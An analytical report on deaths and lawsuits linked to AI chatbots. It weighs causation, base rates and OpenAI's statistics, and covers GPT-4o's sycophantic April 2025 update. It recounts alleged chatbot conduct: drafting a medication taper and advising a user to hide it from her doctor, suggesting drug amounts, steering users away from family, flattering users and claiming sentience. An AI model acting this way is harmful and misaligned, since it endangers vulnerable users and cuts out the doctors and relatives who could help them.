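Some ancient Stoics, including Seneca, defended suicide in certain circumstances, so even an accurate lesson on Stoicism may cover it. Many of the messages in the earlier chats would therefore look like homework, which makes those chats hard to classify. But the question in March and the request in April were explicit, and flagging them would not require an understanding of philosophy.

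The length of the sessions is still unknown. Charbel Habib describes "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", which is far less use than the hours a day in the Raine and Shamblin cases. He also told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. About eleven times a session isn't remarkable in a discussion of Greek ethics, where eudaimonia is a central term and "flourishing" is its usual translation. The count also doesn't separate his words from ChatGPT's.

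The lawyers' announcement doesn't identify the model that answered him. It links the coordinated lawsuits to GPT-4o, the model in most of the earlier ChatGPT cases. But Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. If the philosophical conversations began about three months before he died, GPT-4o could have written some of the early replies, but a later model almost certainly wrote the ones in late March and April. If his father's account of those later replies is accurate, retiring GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

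The evidence that Mathias was well before these conversations has limits. We know of the police finding through lawyers who are suing OpenAI. Investigators can look for abuse or a family crisis, but they can't rule out a depression that nobody noticed, and many people who die by suicide have no diagnosis. One piece of evidence outside the chats supports his father's account. Mathias had taken up painting, and on the back of one canvas he wrote, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." This closely matches what his father says ChatGPT taught him, though Mathias could also have taken the idea from his reading.

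According to the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, his family also alleges that ChatGPT failed to intervene despite having information that he was a minor. Charbel Habib told The San Francisco Focal that the family was "not worried" about ChatGPT, so they probably had no reason to set up parental alerts. About four weeks passed between the question in March and the request in April. OpenAI's safety summaries should bridge gaps like this, but the company introduced them only in May. OpenAI's general defence that ChatGPT is a service doesn't address what ChatGPT wrote to Mathias.

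### Sam Nelson: "Will I be OK if?"

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, blamed only the drugs until she found his conversations with ChatGPT. She recalled thinking, "This robot is becoming his drug buddy," according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026).

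She and Angus Scott, Nelson's other parent, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Their lawyer, Matthew Bergman, told the Daily Journal (*Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026) that he expected this to be the first of several cases about false medical and scientific information, rather than "coaching suicide or engendering delusional behavior".

Nelson began using ChatGPT for homework and troubleshooting in his last year of high school, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*. He later asked it about drugs, often starting with "Will I be OK if?" He asked these questions over 18 months, according to the lawsuit as reported in Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports from the complaint that when his mother asked whether ChatGPT was always reliable,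 he answered that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right".

On the day he died, Nelson described a combination of substances. ChatGPT called it unsafe but did not warn that it could kill him, and then suggested an amount, according to EMARKETER's *New OpenAI lawsuit puts ChatGPT Health under scrutiny*. A reader could easily conclude that the combination was safe at that amount, so the reply may have been worse than one with no warning.

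His parents trace this to the release of GPT-4o in 2024, when they allege that OpenAI relaxed its limits on conversations about drugs and instructed ChatGPT not to sound "judgmental" or "preachy". There is a respectable argument for such a policy, because people who expect a lecture may stop asking, and accurate information about risks can keep a drug user alive. That argument depends on the information being accurate, and the family says that what ChatGPT told him was not.

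The family wants ChatGPT to automatically shut down any conversation about illicit drug use. That rule would also cut off someone asking whether a collapsed friend needs an ambulance. Their demand that OpenAI restore fixed refusals for dangerous medical advice is better targeted.

OpenAI replied that Nelson's conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available" and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. In this reply, OpenAI did not deny what the earlier version wrote. Newer versions may well answer such questions better, but if the earlier version was GPT-4o, as the family alleges, OpenAI kept it available for more than eight months after Nelson died.

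### Bowen Wan: a plan to stop her medication

Wan, a 31-year-old machine learning engineer in Seattle, had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years. In November 2025 Amazon told her it was eliminating her job. She came from China and needed a new employer quickly to stay in the United States. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026), she worried that the medication was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews, so she asked ChatGPT about reducing it.

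Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, allege that GPT-4o wrote her a day-by-day schedule that reduced her medication to nothing in under four weeks. No doctor had approved the schedule. On January 29, 2026, before a medical appointment, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the plan. The doctor ordered a blood test to measure her level of the drug, but she refused it. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT supported her refusal and acknowledged that the test might reveal her unstable levels.

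She died around February 12. According to the family's law firm, the county medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (Colliander, 2026, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*). 凤凰网 reports that the drug's concentration in her blood was a fifth of the therapeutic level. People who take their medication can also die this way, but uncontrolled seizures raise the risk, and stopping the medication makes seizures more likely.

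This is better evidence of causation than there is for any of the suicides. A laboratory can measure whether someone took a drug, and a neurologist can say whether the schedule was dangerous, but no test can measure how much a conversation added to a person's despair. OpenAI could still argue that Wan thought of reducing the medication herself and might have done it anyway. That argument is weaker against the claim that ChatGPT advised her to hide the reduction, because her doctor was already about to check her blood.

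The New York Times analysed the chats and found that Wan expressed worry about the reduction at least 158 times, or more than once a day if she started considering it only after Amazon's notice. When she described confusion and memory gaps, which a doctor would have treated as a reason to stop and reconsider, ChatGPT attributed them to her brain readjusting.

In response to this suit, OpenAI again said that ChatGPT does not replace medical services. But Wan had a doctor, and her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her keep information from that doctor. Like the Raines, they argue that OpenAI set a hard limit for copyright but let users override ChatGPT's medical guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Some flexibility makes sense for a nurse, who doesn't need a reminder to see a doctor with every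 answer, but much less for a patient who wants to stop the drug that prevents her seizures.

### How advice harms people, and what the setting adds

Harm from attachment depends on what the chatbot means to the person, who may want to be with it or may come to trust nobody else. A wrong answer can harm even a sane, hopeful person who believes it and acts on it. Wrong answers about drugs are also closer to being purely a failure of the model than anything in the earlier cases, because the same model would probably give them in another product.

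Some features of the deployment setting still matter, and long reliance is probably the most important. People can check many of a chatbot's answers, for example when a teacher marks their homework or they try a computer fix. After a few years of mostly good answers, a user can reasonably trust the next one. But nobody can safely check an answer to "Will I be OK if?" by trying it. Nelson's remark that ChatGPT "had to be right" suggests that he extended the trust he had gained from checkable answers to ones he couldn't check.

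Personalised plans matter because they look like medical care. A schedule built around one woman's medication and job interviews sets out what she should do tomorrow morning, much as a prescription does, while a leaflet has the same warning for every epilepsy patient not to stop a drug without talking to a doctor.

The role of memory is less clear. A chatbot can write a plan and follow up on it within one long chat, without any stored notes. None of the public accounts establishes whether ChatGPT used cross-conversation memory with Nelson or Wan. In a related lawsuit, a user who survived a pulmonary embolism alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but dropped this advice in later conversations, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health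 disclaimers*.

Privacy also matters, because nobody else saw ChatGPT's replies to Nelson. Pain News Network's columnist argues that Reddit users would probably have voted down the advice he received. Forums also contain plenty of terrible drug advice, but strangers can at least object to it.

This kind of harm can occur without a romantic persona or a lonely user, though attachment may add to it. In 2025, Wan exchanged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, roughly twenty times the average in the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, and came to see it as a friend. Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT used emojis, playlists and "conversational intimacy" to build his trust. People often take advice more readily from a friend, so the same wrong answer could do more damage in these conversations than on a search page.

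Both families accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes this claim in the Wan case. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had become critically ill, because the harm came from the book's ideas. The licence claim may help the families avoid the same result, since a schedule written for one patient is much harder to compare to a published book.

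OpenAI has estimated that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, and in January 2026 it began a limited release of a dedicated health product, ChatGPT Health. Nelson's parents want the company to pause the product until independent experts have tested it. OpenAI told Gizmodo that more than 250 practising physicians give continuous feedback on it. Their feedback should improve its answers, but OpenAI still chooses who checks its work. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also list dangerous medical advice among the harms.

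### "Harry", and whom a chatbot could alert

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. She had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. When she wrote that she was planning to kill herself, Harry urged her to reach out to someone immediately and recommended professional help. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, found the conversations months after her death and described them in a New York Times essay in August 2025.

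Reiley's daughter already had a human therapist, but she told the chatbot, Harry, that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from the therapist. A therapist who learned of a suicide plan could have broken confidentiality to protect her, whereas Harry could only ask her to tell someone. Reiley argued that Harry made it easier for her daughter to hide how bad things were, not that it killed her. Not all of Harry's replies were good, since it also helped her improve the note she left for her parents.

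An alert might not have saved her. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, and adult accounts had no parent to notify. Rottenberg had told her parents in December that she was suicidal, but assured them that they need not worry. An alert could have told them how specific her plans were, and they might then have acted differently. But she may have confided in Harry because it could not report her. If people expect a chatbot to call their family, some will not tell it that they are suicidal, and it will have no warning to detect.

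In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had a warning and could have called the police. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in British Columbia, and then herself. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the families allege that an automated system flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team urged managers to tell the police, and that the managers only closed the account. She then allegedly opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has confirmed the ban and apologised that the company did not alert the police. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and notifies the police when there is an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The shooting came eight months after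 the flag, so the company may not have considered the danger imminent in June. A report might not have prevented the attack either, but closing the account was a poor substitute, because OpenAI could no longer monitor her activity there and she was still able to use ChatGPT.

### What was missing in each case

The table leaves out Tumbler Ridge, where the public evidence mainly concerns escalation. "None reported" means that none appear in the public accounts, but the full logs may contain some.

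| Feature | Mathias Habib | Sam Nelson | Bowen Wan | Sophie Rottenberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Alleged: philosophy mentor | Alleged: friendly "drug coach" | No character reported; she saw it as a friend | Documented: a therapist called Harry |
| Memory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Session length and frequency | Alleged: a few conversations over three months | Alleged: 18 months of drug questions | Documented: over 1,500 messages a week | Months of use; session length unknown |
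| Isolation before use | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Isolation during use | None reported | None reported | None reported | Hid her worst thoughts from people |
| Discouraged from telling others | None reported | None reported | Alleged: told to hide the plan from doctors | Contradicted: Harry urged her to seek help |
| Access by minors | Documented: he was 15 | Adult at death; began in high school | Absent | Absent |
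| Visibility to others | Alleged to be lacking | Alleged to be lacking: mother found the advice after his death | Alleged to be lacking: doctor not told of the plan | Documented as lacking: mother found the chats after her death |
| Crisis handling | Alleged: no end to the chat and no alert | Alleged: a warning, then an amount | Documented: warning signs explained away | Documented: urged to seek help, but no alert |

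Better suicide detection might have helped Mathias, but it would have missed Nelson and Wan. Both kept asking whether they would be all right, and neither was writing about death or violence. A system built to find people who want to die could easily classify those questions as a sign of safety.

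## Which features recurred, and what recurrence can show

The people who died had little in common. They were between 13 and 76 years old and used five different products, and two of them did not want to die and had asked a chatbot about drugs or medication. The table compares twelve of the people who died, in order of date of death.

D means documented and A means alleged, as in the earlier tables. N (absent) means the evidence points against the feature, and U means unknown. The six features again take up nine columns.

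| User | Persona | Memory | Heavy use | Alone before use | Withdrew during use | Steered away from people | Minor | Chats unseen by others | No person brought in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Pierre" (Belgium) | D | U | A | A | A | U | N | A | D |
| Juliana Peralta | D | U | D | A | A | N | D | A | D |
| Sewell Setzer | D | A | A | U | A | U | D | A | D |
| Sophie Rottenberg | D | U | U | U | U | N | N | D | D |
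| Thongbue Wongbandue | D | U | N | A | N | N | N | A | D |
| Adam Raine | D | A | A | U | A | D | D | A | A |
| Sam Nelson | A | U | U | U | U | U | N | A | A |
| Zane Shamblin | D | D | D | N | D | D | N | A | D |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | D | D | A | U | A | D | N | N | A |
| Jonathan Gavalas | D | A | A | A | A | A | N | U | A |
| Bowen Wan | U | U | D | U | U | A | N | A | D |
| Mathias Habib | A | U | N | U | U | U | D | A | A |
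| **Documented** | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| **Alleged** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| **Absent** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| **Unknown** | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The heading "Persona" covers both a character someone wrote and a friend or partner that developed during the chats. "Heavy use" means very long sessions or very frequent messages. "Steered away from people" covers advice not to confide in other people, praise for ignoring them, and support for a belief that they were dangerous. "No person brought in" means that someone showed signs of danger and the product did not involve another human, even if it displayed a hotline.

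The cases of Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti are left out because so little of their chats is public. Including them would raise the number of minors to five, but most of their other features would be listed as unknown.

Persona has the best evidence, with nine documented cases and two alleged ones. Next is the lack of a human in crisis handling, which appears in all twelve rows and is documented in seven.

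Heavy use appears in eight cases and withdrawal in seven, but most of that evidence comes from families and their lawyers. They also supplied most of the evidence that nobody else saw the chats, though I would trust that more, because relatives know best what they had not seen. The evidence is weakest for memory, which lawyers mention often but which is documented for only two people and unknown for seven.

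Some chatbots steered users away from other people, but this was not general chatbot behavior, even if it was among the most dangerous things they did. In the public record, three users got such replies from ChatGPT, and all three used GPT-4o. Juliana's and Rottenberg's chatbots urged them to talk to someone.

### How a death comes to be counted

A death appears in this table only if someone opens the person's devices, finds the chats, is disturbed by them, and tells a reporter, the police or a lawyer. Any feature that makes those steps more likely will seem to recur, even if it did no harm. An affectionate conversation of several thousand messages with a character called Dany is hard to overlook, while a few unemotional exchanges about suicide may never be reported. Teenagers may also be overrepresented, because parents can usually get into their phones, whereas nobody may look at the phone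 of a man who lived alone.

The column for unseen chats partly reflects this process. If a mother reads her son's messages in time and gets him to a hospital, there may be no death to report. Nearly all known deaths would then involve chats that relatives hadn't seen, and we would still need to know how often relatives who see the chats manage to help.

Selection can also hide harm. The table omits any death in which a chatbot encouraged someone who had deleted their chat history or whose family never learned the password.

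How often a feature appears can depend heavily on who makes the report. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of the accounts of mental harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. In 95 of these, people described themselves, and the other 90 came from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians coded social isolation in 30.5% of the self-reports and 84.4% of the reports by other people.

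Relatives may notice a withdrawal that the person doesn't, or they may write in only about the worst cases. Their form also asked directly about isolation, which probably raised the figure. The choice of questions clearly affected the figures for past illness. Coders found a psychiatric diagnosis in 54.7% of first-hand accounts and 8.9% of second-hand ones, but the form for relatives never asked about previous diagnoses. Almost everything about withdrawal in the table above comes from relatives.

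The people in the two collections also differ in age. Only 13 of the 185 reports (7%) concerned someone under 18, compared with four of the twelve people in the table. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk to children. The share in the table is probably higher partly because children's deaths attract attention and parents can sue.

ChatGPT accounts for seven of the twelve cases (58%) and for 68% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Lawyers suing OpenAI cite a March 2025 estimate that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT, so these shares give no reason to think that it is over-represented. The comparison is rough, because many people use several chatbots.

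### A few firms and a common list

The lawyers' memorandum behind the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order clearly shows the overlap between the lawsuits. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project had filed seven of the eight suits it covers, one of them with a third firm. They also had six cases pending against Character.AI. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped prepare the eighth suit, the Raines', before leaving the case. According to the memorandum, this first suit against OpenAI "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims".

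The lawyers allege that ChatGPT had the same features in all eight cases: humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to keep conversations going, round-the-clock availability, and a persistent memory that stored intimate details. The table counts only allegations about a particular person. If it counted the general list, memory would be at least "alleged" in all eight cases, even where nothing is known about what ChatGPT stored for that person.

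Some of the memorandum's wording is boilerplate. The lawyers blame ChatGPT for "AI-related delusional disorder" in all eight cases, including Adam Raine's and Zane Shamblin's, although public accounts of those two men's chats describe despair, not delusions. The lawyers also had a reason to stress similarities, since a court coordinates cases only if they share questions of fact or law. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the motion "a partisan presentation" that may still be helpful.

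Eight complaints with the same list of features are closer to one observation than to eight. The features may really be there, and reusing a theory isn't misconduct, since lawyers who have seen one company's product fail in a certain way should check for the same failure elsewhere. In November 2025 the lawyers were also investigating dozens of other potential claimants, but more suits with the same list would add little evidence.

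In the table, nine of the twelve cases led to lawsuits. The two firms and Edelson, the Raines' current lawyers, have represented families in at least eight of those nine. The other three, concerning Pierre, Wongbandue and Rottenberg, became public through journalists, and no lawsuit is known. They are a small but useful check:

- All three have a documented persona.
- All three have documented crisis handling that brought in nobody.
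- Memory is unknown in all three.
- None has a documented reply steering the person away from others.

Persona and crisis handling therefore recur even in evidence that wasn't gathered for a lawsuit. The evidence that memory recurs depends heavily on the lawsuits and on Soelberg's own posts.

### How common is the feature among everyone else?

Suppose that ten deaths are known and nine of the users had some feature. Whether that is surprising depends on how many comparable users have the same feature and are still alive. An odds ratio expresses the comparison. If *a* is the share of the deaths with the feature and *b* is the share of comparable users with it,

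odds ratio = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

If nine out of ten deaths involved a feature, the odds of the feature among the deaths are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If 60% of comparable users have the feature, their odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the odds ratio is 6, which would be a strong association. If 90% of them have it, their odds are also 9 and the ratio is 1. "Nine out of ten deaths" sounds equally alarming in both cases, but in the second the feature is no more common among the deaths than among comparable users.

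Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 56% to almost 100%. At the low end, the odds ratio in the first example would drop to about 0.8, meaning no association or a slightly negative one.

Memory is on by default, so we learn little from its recurrence. If 95% of users leave it on, twelve people picked at random have a 54% chance of all having it on. The same problem affects the columns for chats that no one else saw and for cases where no person was brought in. Chats are private unless someone shares them, and for most of this period the products had no way to bring in a person when a user was suicidal. Both features therefore also applied to nearly everyone who used the products without coming to harm.

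Those features may still have contributed to the harm. Before cars had seat belts, everyone who died in a crash was unbelted, but so was everyone who survived, so a count of deaths could not have shown whether belts would help. When a feature is almost universal, evidence about its effects has to come from experiments or from comparing outcomes before and after a company changes it.

Using a chatbot as a confidant is less universal, but not rare. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI for companionship. All four minors in the table talked to a chatbot with a persona, though for one of them the only source is his father's account. At a base rate of 52%, all four would do so by chance about 7% of the time.

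Heavy use is different because few people use chatbots that much. If the allegations are right, eight of the twelve people in the table were heavy users. Under the illustrative assumption that 5% of all users are heavy users, that gives an odds ratio of 38. Counting only the three documented cases as heavy users still gives about 6. So heavy use is probably more common among the people who died than among users in general.

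Comparable users are hard to find because, as in the individual cases, the illness that endangers someone may also keep them talking for hours. A fair comparison would match each person who died with living users of the same age who had expressed suicidal thoughts as often, then compare how long they talked and what the chatbot replied. OpenAI and Google have logs that would make much of this possible, but families and outside researchers don't.

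### How many users would die by suicide anyway

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate and the product had no effect on them at all,

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000

of them would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 300 a day.

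The true number could easily be a third higher or lower, because suicide rates vary a lot between countries and age groups, and ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. The user count may also be too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Even if a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, the estimate would still be 81,000 deaths.

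So a person's use of ChatGPT before dying by suicide is no evidence that it contributed to the death, and even a conversation about suicide is only weak evidence. If one in a hundred of those 108,000 people had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, more than a thousand families a year could find such a chat, including many in which the replies had made no difference.

Since 2023, press reports and court filings have linked about twenty deaths to chatbots. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, and the increase would be very hard to detect in national statistics. A 1% reduction would be equally hard to detect. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the small number of known cases about the total effect, or even whether it is good or bad.

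What the chatbot wrote is therefore better evidence than the fact that the person used one, because very few of those thousand families would find a message advising their child not to confide in his mother.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the broadest public source on how many users are in trouble. The company used its own traffic to estimate the share of users affected each week in three categories. The last column applies those shares to today's user base, on the untested assumption that the shares haven't changed.

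| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users at 1.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap and can't be added up. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the results a lot.

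Suppose, for example, that 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and that software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. It would flag 0.145% of all users, almost exactly OpenAI's figure, but fewer than a third of the flagged users would be planning suicide. Software that missed most users planning suicide could flag the same share even if far more users were planning it.

These shares don't measure ChatGPT's effect on its users, since any product with a billion users will have many who are suicidal. But they do give a rough base rate for attachment. At least three of the seven ChatGPT users in the table (Adam, Zane and Soelberg) seem to have been strongly attached to it, compared with 0.15% of weekly users. That gap is far too large to be chance, though lonely and suicidal people are presumably more likely to become attached, and newspapers are most likely to report the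 most dramatic attachments.

One widely repeated statistic from the same post is misleading. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. The figure comes from a test in which 91% of GPT-5's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, which covered more than offering a hotline. OpenAI chose the more than 1,000 conversations in the test because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

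In its May 2026 post on safety summaries, OpenAI reported test results but no new estimates of these shares. An update would show whether attachment fell after the company retired GPT-4o.

### Chat logs from people who report harm

Moore and colleagues studied a much smaller group in much more detail. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The participants came through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project. The Human Line Project also supplied the reports that Morrin and colleagues used, so the two studies may include some of the same people. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which is relevant to the Soelberg case, appears to use the same logs.

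The team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might write, such as "claims to be sentient", and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. That rate is decent for such subjective judgements, but any single figure based on the labels still contains a lot of errors.

The chatbots flattered or agreed with the user in at least 70% of their messages (the paper also gives 80%). In 21.2% of their messages, they claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness. In every log, the user treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed affection for it.

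The study had no comparison group, so its numbers have the same weakness as the lawsuits. GPT-4o wrote most of the messages whose model was known, but it also flattered users who never had a delusion. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so delusions recur in this sample by design. They say their codes can't separate delusional chats from ordinary ones.

Moore and colleagues can compare different moments in the same logs. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it back and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. This could be because a loving persona keeps people talking, but it could equally well be because people who are already absorbed in a long conversation become romantic. The researchers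 accept both readings.

The logs are also informative about crisis handling. The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had coded as suicidal or violent:

| How the chatbot responded | To 69 suicidal messages | To 82 violent messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

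A reply could be counted in more than one row. The chatbots responded much worse to threats against others than to suicide, perhaps because developers have worked more on responses to suicide. All of the data come from 19 people, a few of whom may account for most of the messages.

Switching off a chatbot's memory feature would not always get rid of a persona, because users who are attached enough to it can restore it themselves. Some participants wrote elaborate messages to preserve their chatbot's personality and pasted them into new chats. One had asked the chatbot to write such a message, then reused and refined it across several conversations.

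### People who say a chatbot helped

Of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 (about 3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Maples and colleagues surveyed them for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, a 2024 study that Moore and colleagues cite.

The survey of Replika users deserves to be taken as seriously as the families' accounts, and it has similar weaknesses. The lawsuits include only people for whom something went terribly wrong. The survey covers only current users, so it leaves out anyone who quit the app in disgust and everyone who died. Users also can't know what they would have done without Replika, just as Adam's parents can't know what he would have done without ChatGPT. Suicidal crises often pass, and people may credit whatever they were doing at the time.

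Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. Moore and colleagues describe one in which American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help people who are ill, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI, which were not built as treatment. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat because the people on it get nothing.

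Chatbots gave some good replies even in the cases that ended in death. The chatbot Harry told Rottenberg to contact someone immediately, and the chatbot Hero told Juliana to go to her therapist. Presumably other people read similar messages, sought help, and had no reason to show anyone the chat.

If chatbots help more people than they harm, they could prevent more suicides than they contribute to. That would be a strong argument against banning them, but it would not rebut the Raines' complaint, because ChatGPT could have comforted other users without advising Adam against confiding in his mother.

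## Was it the setting or the model?

If the deployment setting caused most of the harm, similar deaths should occur in similar products whichever model they run on, but if the model caused most of it, deaths should be concentrated among users of particular models and become rarer once a company replaces those models. The known cases partly fit both predictions.

Five of the twelve people compared earlier used models from four companies other than OpenAI. Pierre talked to Chai's version of GPT-J, Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer used Character.AI, Wongbandue used a Meta character, and Gavalas used Google's Gemini. GPT-J and Gemini were built years apart and differ in size and training, but each described death to a suicidal man as a way for the two of them to be together. These cases rule out the idea that only one bad model is dangerous, but most language models may still share a weakness,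 such as continuing a love story wherever it leads.

The other seven people used ChatGPT, and families or reporters have named GPT-4o as the model in five of those cases. The lawyers wrote in the memorandum behind the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order that all eight original cases alleged harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025. But ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot, so its main model would appear in many cases even if that model were no more harmful than its rivals.

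### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. The company made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how one of them went wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out that update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traced this partly to a change in training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence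 of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. By Sunday the company realised the release was a mistake. It changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night as a quick fix, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version was therefore available for about five days at most.

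GPT-4o itself lasted much longer. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after protests from users, some of whom had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

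### The dates side by side

| Date | Death | Change to ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By March 2023 | "Pierre" (Chai) | |
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta (Character.AI) | |
| February 28, 2024 | Sewell Setzer (Character.AI) | |
| May 2024 | | GPT-4o released |
| February 2025 | Sophie Rottenberg | |
| March 28, 2025 | Thongbue Wongbandue (Meta) | |
| April 10, 2025 | | Memory of all past chats, for paying users |
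| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine | |
| April 24–25, 2025 | | Flattering update |
| April 28–29, 2025 | | Rollback |
| May 31, 2025 | Sam Nelson | |
| June 3, 2025 | | Lighter version of the new memory, for free users |
| July 25, 2025 | Zane Shamblin | |
| August 2025 | Stein-Erik Soelberg, Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti | GPT-5 released; GPT-4o withdrawn, then restored |
| October 2, 2025 | Jonathan Gavalas (Gemini) | |
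| About February 12, 2026 | Bowen Wan | |
| February 13, 2026 | | GPT-4o retired |
| April 2026 | Mathias Habib | |

Nobody in the table died while the flattering update was live. Adam died two weeks before its release. After OpenAI went back to a version it considered more balanced, Soelberg's chats became increasingly delusional in May, and ChatGPT praised Zane for ignoring his father in June. Ceccanti's case fits the update's timing best, because his wife says that he came to believe ChatGPT was sentient in April. The update therefore can't explain most of these cases, and rolling it back did not make GPT-4o safe for these users.

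The lawyers also wrote that the eight cases involved "the same version of that product", but only the name can have been the same, because there was an update and a rollback in the more than three months between Adam's and Zane's deaths. The April starting point also doesn't fit Adam's case well. He died that month, but ChatGPT had advised him on March 27 not to open up to his mother, and the last of the four suicide attempts his parents describe was on April 4.

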